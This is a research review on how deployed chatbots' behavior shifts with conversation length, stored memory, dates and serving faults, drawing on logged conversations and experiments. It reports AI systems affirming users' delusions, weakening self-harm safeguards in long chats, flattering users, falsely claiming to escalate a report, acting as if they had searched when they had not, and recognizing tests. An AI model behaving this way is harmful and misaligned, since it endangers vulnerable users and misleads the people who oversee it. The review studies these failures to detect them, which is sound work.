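# Finding context-conditioned behavior shifts in deployed language models from usage data

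## What a context-conditioned shift is and what the logs contain

A large language model produces each reply from its weights and the text it is given. A provider usually leaves a released model's weights unchanged for weeks or months, but the text differs in every conversation and grows with every turn. The same model can therefore respond to the same question differently at the start of a chat and much later in it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep records of many of these conversations, and with enough records a provider can count how often such changes happen and look for their causes.

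At turn 3 of a conversation, a chatbot might tell a user that there is no good evidence for his belief that the world is a computer simulation, then at turn 300, with the same weights, help him collect evidence for it. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested a controlled version of this. A researcher played a depressed, isolated user called Lee in a 116-turn conversation with OpenAI's GPT-5.0 Instant, during which the simulation theory developed into a delusion. The team then sent the same worrying messages to five models with none of that conversation, its first 50 turns, or all 116 as context. GPT-4o denied being conscious with no history, but called itself "an emergent mind" with the full history. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky conduct, such as accepting the delusion as true. GPT-4o's mean score rose from 0.77 with no history to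 1.50 with 50 turns and 2.12 with all 116. The team drew only one reply per message in each condition, so the individual figures are rough, but the rise is too consistent across messages to be due to chance.

Two of the five models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant, shifted the other way and intervened more strongly when they had more of the same conversation to read, so a shift can be an improvement. It can also be sudden. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent fifteen models the same 30 messages from a simulated user developing psychosis. Claude Opus 4.1 did not settle on a clinical reading of the user's ideas during the first twenty messages, then abruptly switched to one on the twenty-first.

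### Definition and notation

One transcript cannot establish a shift, because the same model will give different replies to the same prompt. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) therefore sample many replies under fixed conditions, change the prompt, sample again, and measure how far the distribution of replies has moved.

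Let M be a model whose weights and sampling settings stay fixed. Let h be a *conversation prefix*, meaning everything the model reads before a given reply: the system prompt (standing instructions from the provider or a developer), the earlier turns, the results of any tools, and any stored memory. Let B be a behavior, such as endorsing a false belief, and let c be some feature of the prefix. P(B | h, M) is then the probability that the next reply shows B, and the effect of c is

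Δ(c, h) = P(B | h with c, M) − P(B | h without c, M).

A *context-conditioned behavior shift* exists where Δ is not zero. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same definition in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, where they compare a model's answers to the same question with no accumulated context and after context has built up. In their experiments, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions after ten rounds of debate with another model. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions after only reading texts, so c can be a set of documents as well as a long conversation. By "belief" they mean an answer or a choice of tool that an observer can record, which is all the definition above requires.

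Most charts plot *prevalence* rather than Δ. For a population D of prefixes, such as all English-language chats in one week, the prevalence r(B, M, D) is the average of P(B | h, M) over D. Analysts estimate it as the share of assistant turns that show B. The difference in prevalence between long and short chats is not Δ, because long chats come from different people with different requests.

Δ also depends on what "the same prefix without c" means, and the analyst has to settle that before choosing a method. A date line in a system prompt is easy to change by itself, but it is hard to change a conversation's length without also changing its content. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real conversations from people who had suffered delusions while using chatbots, and added up to several hundred of the preceding messages to the history. When a user expressed suicidal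 thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 more messages of history. This increase reflects both the added length and the content of those messages, so it does not isolate the effect of length.

### Three other changes that look the same on a chart

If the weekly prevalence of some behavior doubles, a context-conditioned shift is one possible cause. The cause could also be a change in M, a change in D, or a fault in the *serving system*, which is the routing, hardware, caching, prompts and settings through which a provider runs a model.

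A new model version is the simplest of these. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models used the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if they had run a search. The paper calls this "calculator hacking". In a plot of ChatGPT traffic that didn't separate model versions, the behavior would have appeared suddenly, with no visible cause.

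A behavior can become more or less common in the logs because users send different messages, even if the model would respond to any given message as it did before. When schools reopen, for example, more people ask for help with homework, so any behavior that is common in homework replies becomes more prevalent. The same thing can happen within a conversation. If people tend to leave painful subjects until late, replies at turn 300 will differ from replies at turn 3 even if the model would have responded identically to the same message at either point.

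Serving faults can be the hardest to tell apart from a true shift because some occur only in certain contexts. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug in its coding tool that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for over an hour. The assistant seemed forgetful and repetitive to users in resumed sessions, and on a chart of quality against idle time, the model would have appeared to handle interruptions badly. A transcript of the visible messages would have looked complete because the bug removed only earlier reasoning from the model's context.

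That month Anthropic also added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of replies, found that coding quality fell, and removed the line. The system prompt is part of the prefix, so under the definition this was a context-conditioned shift, where c is the provider's edit. This kind of shift is the easiest to investigate if the log records which system prompt was used.

These kinds of change can also combine. For example, a behavior might occur in 1% of replies in short chats and, because of a true context effect, in 3% of replies in long ones. If long chats grow from 10% to 30% of traffic, overall prevalence rises from 1.2% to 1.6% because users encounter the context effect more often, even though the effect itself hasn't changed. Williams and colleagues found considerable unexplained variation of this sort in real traffic. For the median category of misbehavior, the rate varied more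 within a single deployment than between successive models. They could not separate the causes because OpenAI had also been updating system prompts during that time. For the categories that varied most, the change of model mattered more.

### What a log record holds

A log record is built around one reply. The fields below are the ones an analyst needs, and each leaves something open.

| Field | Contents | What it leaves open |
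|---|---|---|
| Conversation prefix | System prompt, earlier turns, tool results, stored memory | Whether the model received all of it |
| Reply | Text, tool calls, sometimes the model's reasoning | What another draw would have produced |
| Timestamps | When each message arrived | What date the model assumed |
| Model and prompt version | Which weights and which standing instructions were in use | Faults elsewhere in the serving system |
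| Account fields | Plan, country, language, account age | Who was typing, and in what state |
| Feedback | Ratings, reports, requests for another answer | What the users who gave none thought |

Few analysts have all of this. Moore and colleagues worked from transcripts provided by 18 users and could not identify the model behind 26% of the conversation windows they selected. They also lacked the system prompts and the memory that ChatGPT carries between chats. When they ran GPT-4o again on these histories, 50.3% of its replies showed delusion-related behaviors, compared with 86.2% of the original replies, most of which GPT-4o had also written. Some of that gap was inevitable because the team had picked the windows for their bad replies. They suspect that the missing prompts, memory and model snapshots account for some of the rest, but the two effects can't be separated using the transcripts.

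Providers hold fuller records but do not analyze all of them. The ChatGPT study by Williams and colleagues covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. It excluded temporary chats, employees, business customers on the Enterprise plan, developers using the programming interface (API), the Codex coding tool, and any conversation with a file attached. Its rates describe only the remaining conversations, so they would not show a shift that appears only when a model reads an uploaded document.

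Even the best log doesn't show what the user intended or what happened after the chat. A person who writes that the chatbot is alive may believe it or may be drafting a novel. The model faces the same ambiguity. When Moore and colleagues read the reasoning of one Qwen model, they often found it justifying a harmful reply by treating the conversation as fiction or roleplay. The log also ends when the user closes the window, so it doesn't show whether he felt better after some sleep or stopped taking his medication.

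A model's replies are poor evidence about the system that produced them. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) examines more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a user, Allan Brooks. For nearly a month, ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. When he tried to report this to OpenAI, ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review, which Adler counts among its false promises. To find out whether a report was actually escalated, an analyst has to check a log field other than the reply text.

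### Recorded and latent features

Turn count, hour of the day, model version and the time since the last message are *recorded* features, which are in the log or which a line of code can compute from it. *Latent* features are those that a person or program has to infer from the text, such as the date the model assumes, the user's state of mind, and whether the model treats the conversation as a test.

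Whether a feature is recorded or must be inferred depends on the log. For example, if the system prompt states today's date, the date the model was told is a recorded feature, though the model may still reason as if it were some other year. If the prompt doesn't state the date, the analyst can only look for hints in the replies.

Text supports only limited inferences about the people and models that produced it. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) labeled messages from 19 people who had gone through severe delusional episodes, and it warns that the labels describe what a message contained, not the person's conviction, distress or clinical condition. Labels on the chatbot's messages likewise describe its output, not any internal state. A claim such as "the model flatters users who are losing touch with reality" is therefore a claim about users whose messages read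 that way. If one classifier reads a whole conversation to decide both whether the user is deluded and whether the reply endorses the delusion, a fawning reply can make the user look more deluded than he is. The two labels will then be correlated partly because of how they were assigned.

### Why tests before release miss these shifts

Most tests that developers run before releasing a model are short, though in principle they could vary the context as widely as users do. Nicholls and colleagues note that even earlier multi-turn studies typically ran for 8 to 20 turns, while reported cases of chatbot-linked delusion often span hundreds or thousands of exchanges. Moore and colleagues kept their main test to windows of 20 messages because longer histories cost much more to run and reliably removing personal details from them proved infeasible.

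Short tests can give wrong results as well as incomplete ones. Luthra's *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (November 2026) describes small experiments, mostly on Claude Haiku 5.5, that took claims the model had affirmed in conversation and presented them on their own. The model criticized them correctly, so it would have passed a test made of isolated claims. OpenAI had a similar problem with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use revealed failures that existing evaluations had missed, and that OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. The company now argues that tests should match the length of real use.

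Longer tests would still cover only the contexts that somebody thought of. Garcia-Lorite and Merino concede this about their own method, since there are too many ways to vary a prompt to test them all, and some of the ones that matter come to light only in deployment. Testers also tend to use the API rather than the chat apps that people use. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* and point out that almost no one tests the apps.

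A model may also behave well because it can tell that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it classed 98.9–100% of the traditional tests as tests, against 5.38% of production conversations. Looking like a test is therefore a context feature, present in nearly every test and rare in the traffic that the tests are supposed to predict, though a model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily act on it. To address this, OpenAI uses the new model to regenerate replies to logged prefixes before release, which again requires the logs.

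Logs contain long conversations and unusual contexts, but nobody assigned those contexts to users at random, so the analyst has to work in a particular order. The analyst starts with labeling, which means defining the behavior and measuring how well a grader (a language model or classifier that reads each turn) detects it. The analyst then compares turns with and without the feature, adjusting for differences in users and their requests. If a difference remains, replaying the logged prefixes with the feature changed tests whether the feature is responsible. These steps require a suspected shift, so the analyst also has to search for shifts no one has proposed, and then monitor the traffic for new ones as models, prompts and users change.

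## How behavior changes as context accumulates

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that could change a chatbot's replies over a long conversation. The model may pick up a pattern from examples in the text, stay consistent with its own earlier replies, give less weight to instructions from the start, or take on a role. Under each mechanism, behavior should change with turn number in a different way. Researchers can seldom tell which mechanism is at work from logs alone, because long and short chats come from different people, and most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments.

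### Learning from examples in the context

Through in-context learning, language models can pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. In a chat, every earlier exchange can serve as an example. If the last ten replies were flattering, the transcript looks like one from an assistant that flatters, so the most likely continuation is more flattery. The first few examples contribute most to the pattern, so behavior should change quickly at first and then level off.

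Very few examples may be enough to change a model's behavior. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a script of three exchanges. In the first, the user announces that it is opposite day. In the other two, the assistant answers easy questions wrongly, for instance by agreeing that the Earth is larger than the sun. Gemma's accuracy on other general-knowledge questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. Because the script also contains an instruction, the drop can't be attributed to the examples alone, and two examples are too few to show whether the effect levels off.

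### Consistency with earlier replies

Each reply a model writes becomes part of the context for its later replies. By turn 5, a guess made at turn 2 is just another line in the transcript, and the model may build on it even after the user has contradicted it. Within a single conversation, behavior should therefore stay the same until the first bad reply, then change abruptly and stay changed.

Averaging over many conversations hides abrupt changes within each one. If each reply has a 1% chance of introducing a lapse that then persists, the share of conversations affected after t turns is 1 − 0.99^t, or about 10% at turn 10 and 63% at turn 100. On a chart this looks like gradual drift, even though each affected conversation changed at a single turn.

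Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and mentions only later how many snowballs he wants, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average than when the model received the whole instruction at once. When the team put the same pieces into a single message, models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

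The models' consistency declined much more than their best scores. For a given instruction, the 90th-percentile score fell by 16% on average, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. Laban and Hayashi found that models answered too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then relied on those answers. If the result depends on whether an early reply happens to go wrong, one would expect scores to vary widely between runs.

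*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by replacing every earlier assistant reply in finished conversations of the same kind with the word "Acknowledged" and having the model write the final reply again. Newer models still did worse when the task came in pieces. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores dropped by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for GPT-4o. Removing the models' earlier replies raised final scores by 0.027 on average, roughly a seventh of the average drop across the five models tested.

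That average is small because large effects in opposite directions partly cancel out. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involve calling software functions and fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, perhaps because the model still needed code from its earlier replies. The team also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, but because the conversations were chosen for their failures, some would also have improved if simply rerun. The distance between the replaced reply and the final message made almost no difference, which is evidence against the idea that recent replies matter most.

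Carry-over also happens in real chats. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) generated 729 GPT-5.2 replies within 150 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. A second model flagged 14.3% of the replies for errors or habits carried over from earlier ones. In one example, a user asks for code that uses a different clustering method, and the model keeps a setting from the old one. When the team replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the carry-over disappeared in all 96 flagged replies they retested. This result partly follows from the test's design, since unrelated text leaves nothing relevant to carry over, but it does show that length alone had not caused the problem.

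### Weakening of early instructions

The networks behind these models weight each earlier token (a word or part of a word) by giving it a score s and then normalizing:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

Attention weights add up to 1, so the system prompt shares a fixed total with every new token. If all tokens scored equally, a 500-token system prompt would receive half the weight in a 1,000-token conversation and 1% in a 50,000-token one. Trained models can resist this dilution by scoring instructions highly, but the instructions still share the total with all other tokens. Under this mechanism, instruction-following should decline slowly as tokens accumulate and recover when somebody repeats the instruction.

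Repeating earlier instructions recovers only part of the lost performance. When Laban and Hayashi added a final message restating every detail, GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 93.0 it scored with the full instruction at the start. Restating all the earlier details at every turn raised the score only to 65.3. The remaining gap suggests that mistaken replies kept hurting performance even when the instructions had just been repeated. The models also relied more on the first and last turns than on those in between, which wouldn't happen if the oldest text simply lost influence over time.

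A smooth loss of weight can still change behavior abruptly, because the most likely output changes only when one continuation overtakes another in probability. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) derives a formula for n*, the number of acceptable outputs a simplified model produces before it tips to an undesirable one. Earlier text that resembles the undesirable output lowers n*, and text that opposes it raises n*. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) compares formulas of this kind with tipping in models of 124 million to 12 billion parameters, all small compared with commercial chatbots. The sudden switch that Sterna and colleagues saw in Claude Opus 4.1 at the twenty-first message would fit this account and a change of role equally well.

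### Role-play and drift from the assistant persona

Developers train a model to play a helpful assistant, but it can also play many other characters. On the role-play account, the model continues in the voice of whichever character the conversation suggests. Its behavior could then change within a turn or two and change back just as quickly, or stay the same through hundreds of turns of ordinary work.

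Lampinen and colleagues looked for signs of this inside Gemma 3. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed true and false answers to yes/no questions, and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. They included opposite-day questions in the training data so that the classifier would track factuality rather than the answer the model was about to give. They then gave Gemma two conversations to read, one about whether the model was conscious and one in which the assistant talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

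On questions about the conversation's own topic, the classifier's verdicts flipped, so that it labeled false answers as factual. Gemma's accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99.0% to 95.0% on general facts. Gemma had written neither conversation, though the researchers saw much the same flip when they held a similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself. A model can therefore shift in response to replies that another model wrote, which matters to anyone who replays old logs with a new model.

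Two further tests suggest that the model is playing a role rather than lastingly changing what it treats as true. In a scripted argument between two AIs about whether they were conscious, the classifier's verdicts switched back and forth depending on which AI was speaking. Science fiction stories on related themes had much less effect than conversations involving the assistant. But the team tested only a handful of conversations and saw little change in the smallest version of Gemma.

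In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how models drift from their default assistant character over whole conversations. They had three open models play 275 characters, such as a consultant and a ghost, and found a direction in the models' internal activity that runs from the default assistant to characters unlike it. They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains, with another AI as the user. The models stayed near the assistant end in coding and writing chats, but all three drifted away from it in therapy-like chats and philosophical discussions about AI.

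This drift is relevant to safety. In two-turn tests, models were more likely to comply with a harmful request if their first reply lay further from the assistant end, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. An intervention provides better evidence of cause than these correlations. Keeping the models' internal activity within its usual range reduced harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss on capability tests.

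Much of the drift may occur because users' messages become more personal. The latest user message predicted fairly well where the next reply would fall on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77). Lu and colleagues didn't test how much the earlier conversation adds to this prediction, so accumulated context may also have some effect of its own.

### Stated opinions and choices of action

Geng and colleagues compared models' stated positions before and after a debate or some reading. They also gave the models tasks in which the choice of a tool or action implied a position, such as booking a vegan restaurant, because a change in what a model writes would matter less if its actions stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of cases that changed.

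| Model | Stated position, after debate | Action, after debate | Stated position, after reading | Action, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |

The models' actions also changed, but not at the same rate as their stated positions. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more often than its stated positions, and GPT-5 did the reverse. These rates include any responses that would have changed if the model had been sampled again with no added context.

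When one model tried to persuade another over two to ten rounds, stated positions changed early and then leveled off, while actions kept changing. An analyst who tracked only the opinions in a model's replies would see them level off and might miss continuing changes in its tool calls.

### Stored memory and sycophancy

Context can also carry over from one chat to the next. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks. Each student's use averaged 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens. They then asked five models for advice on ten situations adapted from Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

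The models answered with no history, with a student's actual chats, or with a memory profile that a model had distilled from those chats. The profile raised the sycophancy rate by 45 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 in GPT-4.1 Mini, while the full chats raised it by 12, 2 and 4 points. Llama 4 Scout's rate rose 25 points with the chats but did not change significantly with the profile. GPT-5.1's rate did not change significantly with either.

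The profiles came with an instruction to personalize the reply, which may explain some of their effect. A separate test of two models examined another kind of sycophancy, in which political explanations move toward a student's own views. This happened only when the model could infer those views from the chat history.

A memory profile is present from the first turn of every new chat, so a plot of behavior against turn number would not show a shift caused by the profile. To detect the shift, the analyst would have to compare accounts or chats with and without stored memory.

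### Evidence for stability

Some researchers argue that drift reaches a limit. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, compared the next-token probabilities of small open models with those of GPT-4.1, which read the same history along with the user's original goal. Their measure, D, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match. They fitted

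Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ + noise.

If b is negative, a high divergence tends to fall back toward an equilibrium at −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B in simulated customer-service conversations, the estimated equilibrium was 20.4. It dropped to 17.6 when the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7.

The equation makes the case look stronger than it is, because a noisy measurement that happens to be high at one turn will usually be lower at the next. So b can be negative even if nothing pulls the model back. GPT-4.1 read the same conversation, so any drift the two models shared could cancel out. The customer-service models were also playing the customer, and a second experiment, on rewriting text, lasted only eight turns. Still, a separate AI judge rated the customer-service replies as steady or slightly better over time, which supports stability at least over short conversations.

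Huang and colleagues gave four models shortened versions of logged user conversations and had GPT-5 judge the quality of their replies. Replacing the assistant's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often maintained or improved quality, and the most recent exchange alone was often enough. One reason is that 36.4% of the users' requests were largely self-contained. If removing most of the history doesn't lower quality, that history probably has little effect on the typical reply. However, a judge of general quality could easily miss a rare behavior that rose from 0.1% to 0.3% of replies.

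### Separating turns, tokens and content

Turns, tokens and content normally grow together, but a few experiments held some of them fixed.

| Experiment | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and Hayashi: one task in 1 to 8 pieces | Number of turns | Information in the task | Reliability fell at two turns; finer splitting made little difference |
| Li and colleagues: short or long filler in place of replies | Tokens | Number of turns and user messages | Scores rose by 0.069 with short filler and 0.068 with long |
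| Jain and colleagues: unrelated chats as history | Presence of unrelated text | Advice question | Sycophancy rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Geng and colleagues: 5,000 to 80,000 tokens of political books | Amount read | Survey questions | Shifts grew with length for conservative books; for progressive ones they came early or not at all |

The filler comparison best isolates the effect of length. Li and colleagues ran it on 264 conversations, using filler with the same number of words as each original reply. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.039 to 0.035, so a small effect is still possible. These conversations were also short, so the result may not hold after hundreds of turns.

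Jain and colleagues found that adding unrelated chats with no information about the student made some models more agreeable, so extra text can change behavior regardless of its content. They also found that a brief memory profile often had more effect than the long history it was based on, so a large shift doesn't require many tokens.

Even when content clearly matters, it is hard to tell which part of it causes the shift. Geng and colleagues tried to find which sentences in the political books were responsible. With conservative books, Grok 4 changed its position in 90.0% of cases. The rate was still 90.0% after they masked the 200 sentences most relevant to each question, so they attributed the shift to the broader framing of the text. But the 50 most relevant sentences alone also produced a 90.0% rate. Either part of the text seems to have been enough to cause the shift. The test used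 only three conservative books and ten topics, so small differences between conditions mean little.

### What OpenAI has reported about long conversations

The clearest acknowledgment from a provider is OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025). OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade," meaning that the training may have less influence on the replies. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI gave no rates and didn't identify a mechanism.

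OpenAI has since reported that an updated GPT-5 is more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further training to recognize warning signs that build up gradually. In tests with long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so the first figure could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The company also designed the test conversations to be difficult, so the results don't measure how common unsafe replies are in ordinary traffic.

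When an internal model built for long autonomous tasks behaved in unwanted ways, OpenAI paused access to it, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring.

The May 2026 update also introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious risk that ChatGPT can use in later chats for a limited time. In tests across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI still calls recognizing risk that emerges gradually a "difficult, long-term challenge." The summaries also make logs harder to analyze, because two chats with identical visible messages may now receive different replies if only one user has a summary on file.

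## Effects of date, time of day and the serving system

A language model has no clock, so given the same text, weights and settings, it assigns the same probabilities to its next word at any time on any date. If its behavior changes with the date or time of day, the cause is its input text, the serving system, or a change in who is writing to it. Each of these causes leaves a different pattern in the logs.

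| Route | When behavior changes | Where it changes | What removes the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the text | At midnight or New Year, in the time zone of the date line | Only in chats that contain a date | Sending the same messages with a fixed date |
| Serving system | When the provider changes software or settings, or when traffic is heavy | Often only on some servers or in some kinds of session | Sending the same request to a sound server |
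| Who is writing | Gradually, with users' local time, school terms and holidays | In the topics those users bring up | Comparing replies to identical messages |

If most of a product's users live in one country, its servers are busiest when those users are awake, so the effects of server load and local time are hard to tell apart. A provider can separate them by sending a fixed set of test messages every hour. Users don't influence those messages, so if the text also contains no date, any daily pattern in the replies comes from the serving system.

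### The date a model assumes

Many chat products put today's date in the system prompt. Without it, a model has to infer the date from hints in the conversation and what it learned in training. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar et al., 2026) measures the year that models assume in two ways. The *declarative* year is the one a model gives when asked. The *associative* year comes from verb tense. The researchers gave a model phrases such as "In 1960 there", varying the year, and checked whether the next word was more likely to be a past form such as "was" or a present or future form such as "will". The associative year is the first year for which the present and future forms were more likely.

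In 13 base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions, the associative year differed by an average of 0.85 years from the year the training data ended. An older method, based on how well a model predicts dated text, was off by 2.71 years. The declarative year forms later, during instruction training. Before that training, the small open model OLMo 2 1B gave answers that averaged 2011 and varied widely with the wording of the question. Afterward, it answered 2023 to every wording. Adding a constant to all the years in the instruction data moved the model's answer by the same amount.

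Telling a model the date changes the year it states far more than its associative year. The team wrote system prompts giving each year from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo trained with such prompts stated the prompt's year 94.6% of the time, but its associative year matched in only 1.7% of cases and stayed between 2019 and 2030. Qwen3.5-27B did best among nine other models. It always stated the prompt's year, and its verb tense matched that year 53.3% of the time. These scores count only exact matches, so they miss partial movement in the larger models. Retraining OLMo on shifted years moved its associative year to the target in one case out of eight. Editing its weights directly brought the associative year within six years of every target, but the model still gave the current year as 2022 or 2023.

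An analyst who checks a date line by asking the model what year it is may therefore conclude that the line works, even though other behavior still follows the training data. Verb tense after a three-word fragment is a narrow test, and the team did not measure whether the associative year affects advice or tool use. Outdated knowledge can affect advice. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain blood lead level in factory workers called for action. The model relied on older, laxer American standards and gave no sign that its information might be out of date, although that level had become the European Union's limit in February 2024.

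Models are also unreliable at reporting their own knowledge cutoffs. Pęzik and colleagues asked each model 1,713 questions about news events and looked for the dates at which its accuracy dropped. Grok-4's accuracy held until late 2024, but its stated cutoff was November 2023. GPT-OSS-120B's stated cutoff was September 2021, two years before its measured cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy dropped twice, in February 2023 and December 2024, and it declined to answer nearly half the questions about events between those dates. A single assumed date may not adequately describe such a model.

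If a model's prompt has no date line, logs should show mistakes such as presenting last year's product as the newest becoming gradually more common until a new model replaces it, because the model keeps assuming the same year as time passes. A reaction to a stated date would instead start from one day to the next. For example, a model trained to misbehave in a particular year would start when that year began.

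### The December 2023 claim

The best-known claim about dates concerns GPT-4. In late 2023 many ChatGPT users complained that it had become lazy and left code unfinished. OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since November 11. Some users then proposed that GPT-4 had learned from human writing that people do less work in December.

Rob Lynch, a developer, used the API to test whether the date in the system prompt affects the length of GPT-4 Turbo's replies. He sent the same programming request under two system prompts, one giving a date in May and the other a date in December, and collected 477 replies to each. The May replies averaged 4,298 characters and the December replies 4,086, a difference of 5% with a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷. Others, including the researcher Ian Arawjo, reran the comparison and found no significant difference.

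Lynch's design was sound in that only the date differed between the two groups. The tiny p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for that prompt, but 477 replies to one request are weak evidence about other requests. Almost any edit to a system prompt may change the length of replies slightly, so he would also have needed to try the other ten months to show that December was special. The failed replications are inconclusive too. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of about 630 characters among individual replies, so a rerun with 80 replies per date would miss a real difference of this size more than four times in ten. Even if the effect was real, replies that are 5% shorter don't explain complaints about unfinished code.

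### Time of day

Users also suspect that chatbots get worse at busy hours. To test this, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, sent GPT-4o the same multiple-choice question about batteries and light bulbs ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025. They kept the model snapshot, prompt and settings fixed, and scored each of the 6,930 replies from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.632, with no upward or downward trend.

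Tschisgale and Wulff then averaged each group of ten scores and used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into regular cycles. Six cycles passed their significance test, with lengths of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. Together they accounted for 20.3% of the variance and a swing of up to 0.139 points. There was no peak at 24 hours, which Tschisgale and Wulff explain by proposing a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends. This would produce cycles of about 21.0 and 28.0 hours instead of a 24-hour one. The observed 21.0-hour cycle fits this prediction well, and the 30.9-hour cycle fits it less closely.

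Because the question never changed, a change in users cannot explain the result. Neither can the prompt's text, unless OpenAI adds a hidden date to API requests. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect server load. When traffic is heavy, a provider could save computing power by shortening prompts or sending some requests to a compressed copy of the model, which might lower quality. But they had no information from inside OpenAI's servers and acknowledge that they haven't established a cause.

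Chance could explain most of the pattern. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so the average of ten replies would have a variance of about 0.26²/10, or 0.0068, even if the system never changed. The sizes reported for the six cycles, together with their 20.3% share of the variance, imply a total variance of about 0.0069, which leaves very little for real changes over time. Each of about 88 frequencies was also tested separately at the 5% level, so four or five would be expected to pass by chance.

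The study therefore doesn't establish a daily or weekly rhythm, though a small one could exist. A stronger test would specify the 24-hour and 7-day cycles in advance and collect many more replies at each time. Tschisgale and Wulff also suggest repeating the test on a locally hosted model, which has no shared load. If the same cycles appeared there, server load could not be the cause.

### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

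Identical weights don't guarantee identical replies, as Anthropic's account of three faults in 2025 shows. When users complained in 2024 that Claude 3 had got worse, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that every server loaded an identical copy of the model and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote, in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced.

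In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), Anthropic denies that it ever lowers quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load" and attributes the decline in quality to bugs. Starting on August 5, the largest bug sent some short Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming version with a context window of one million tokens. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31.

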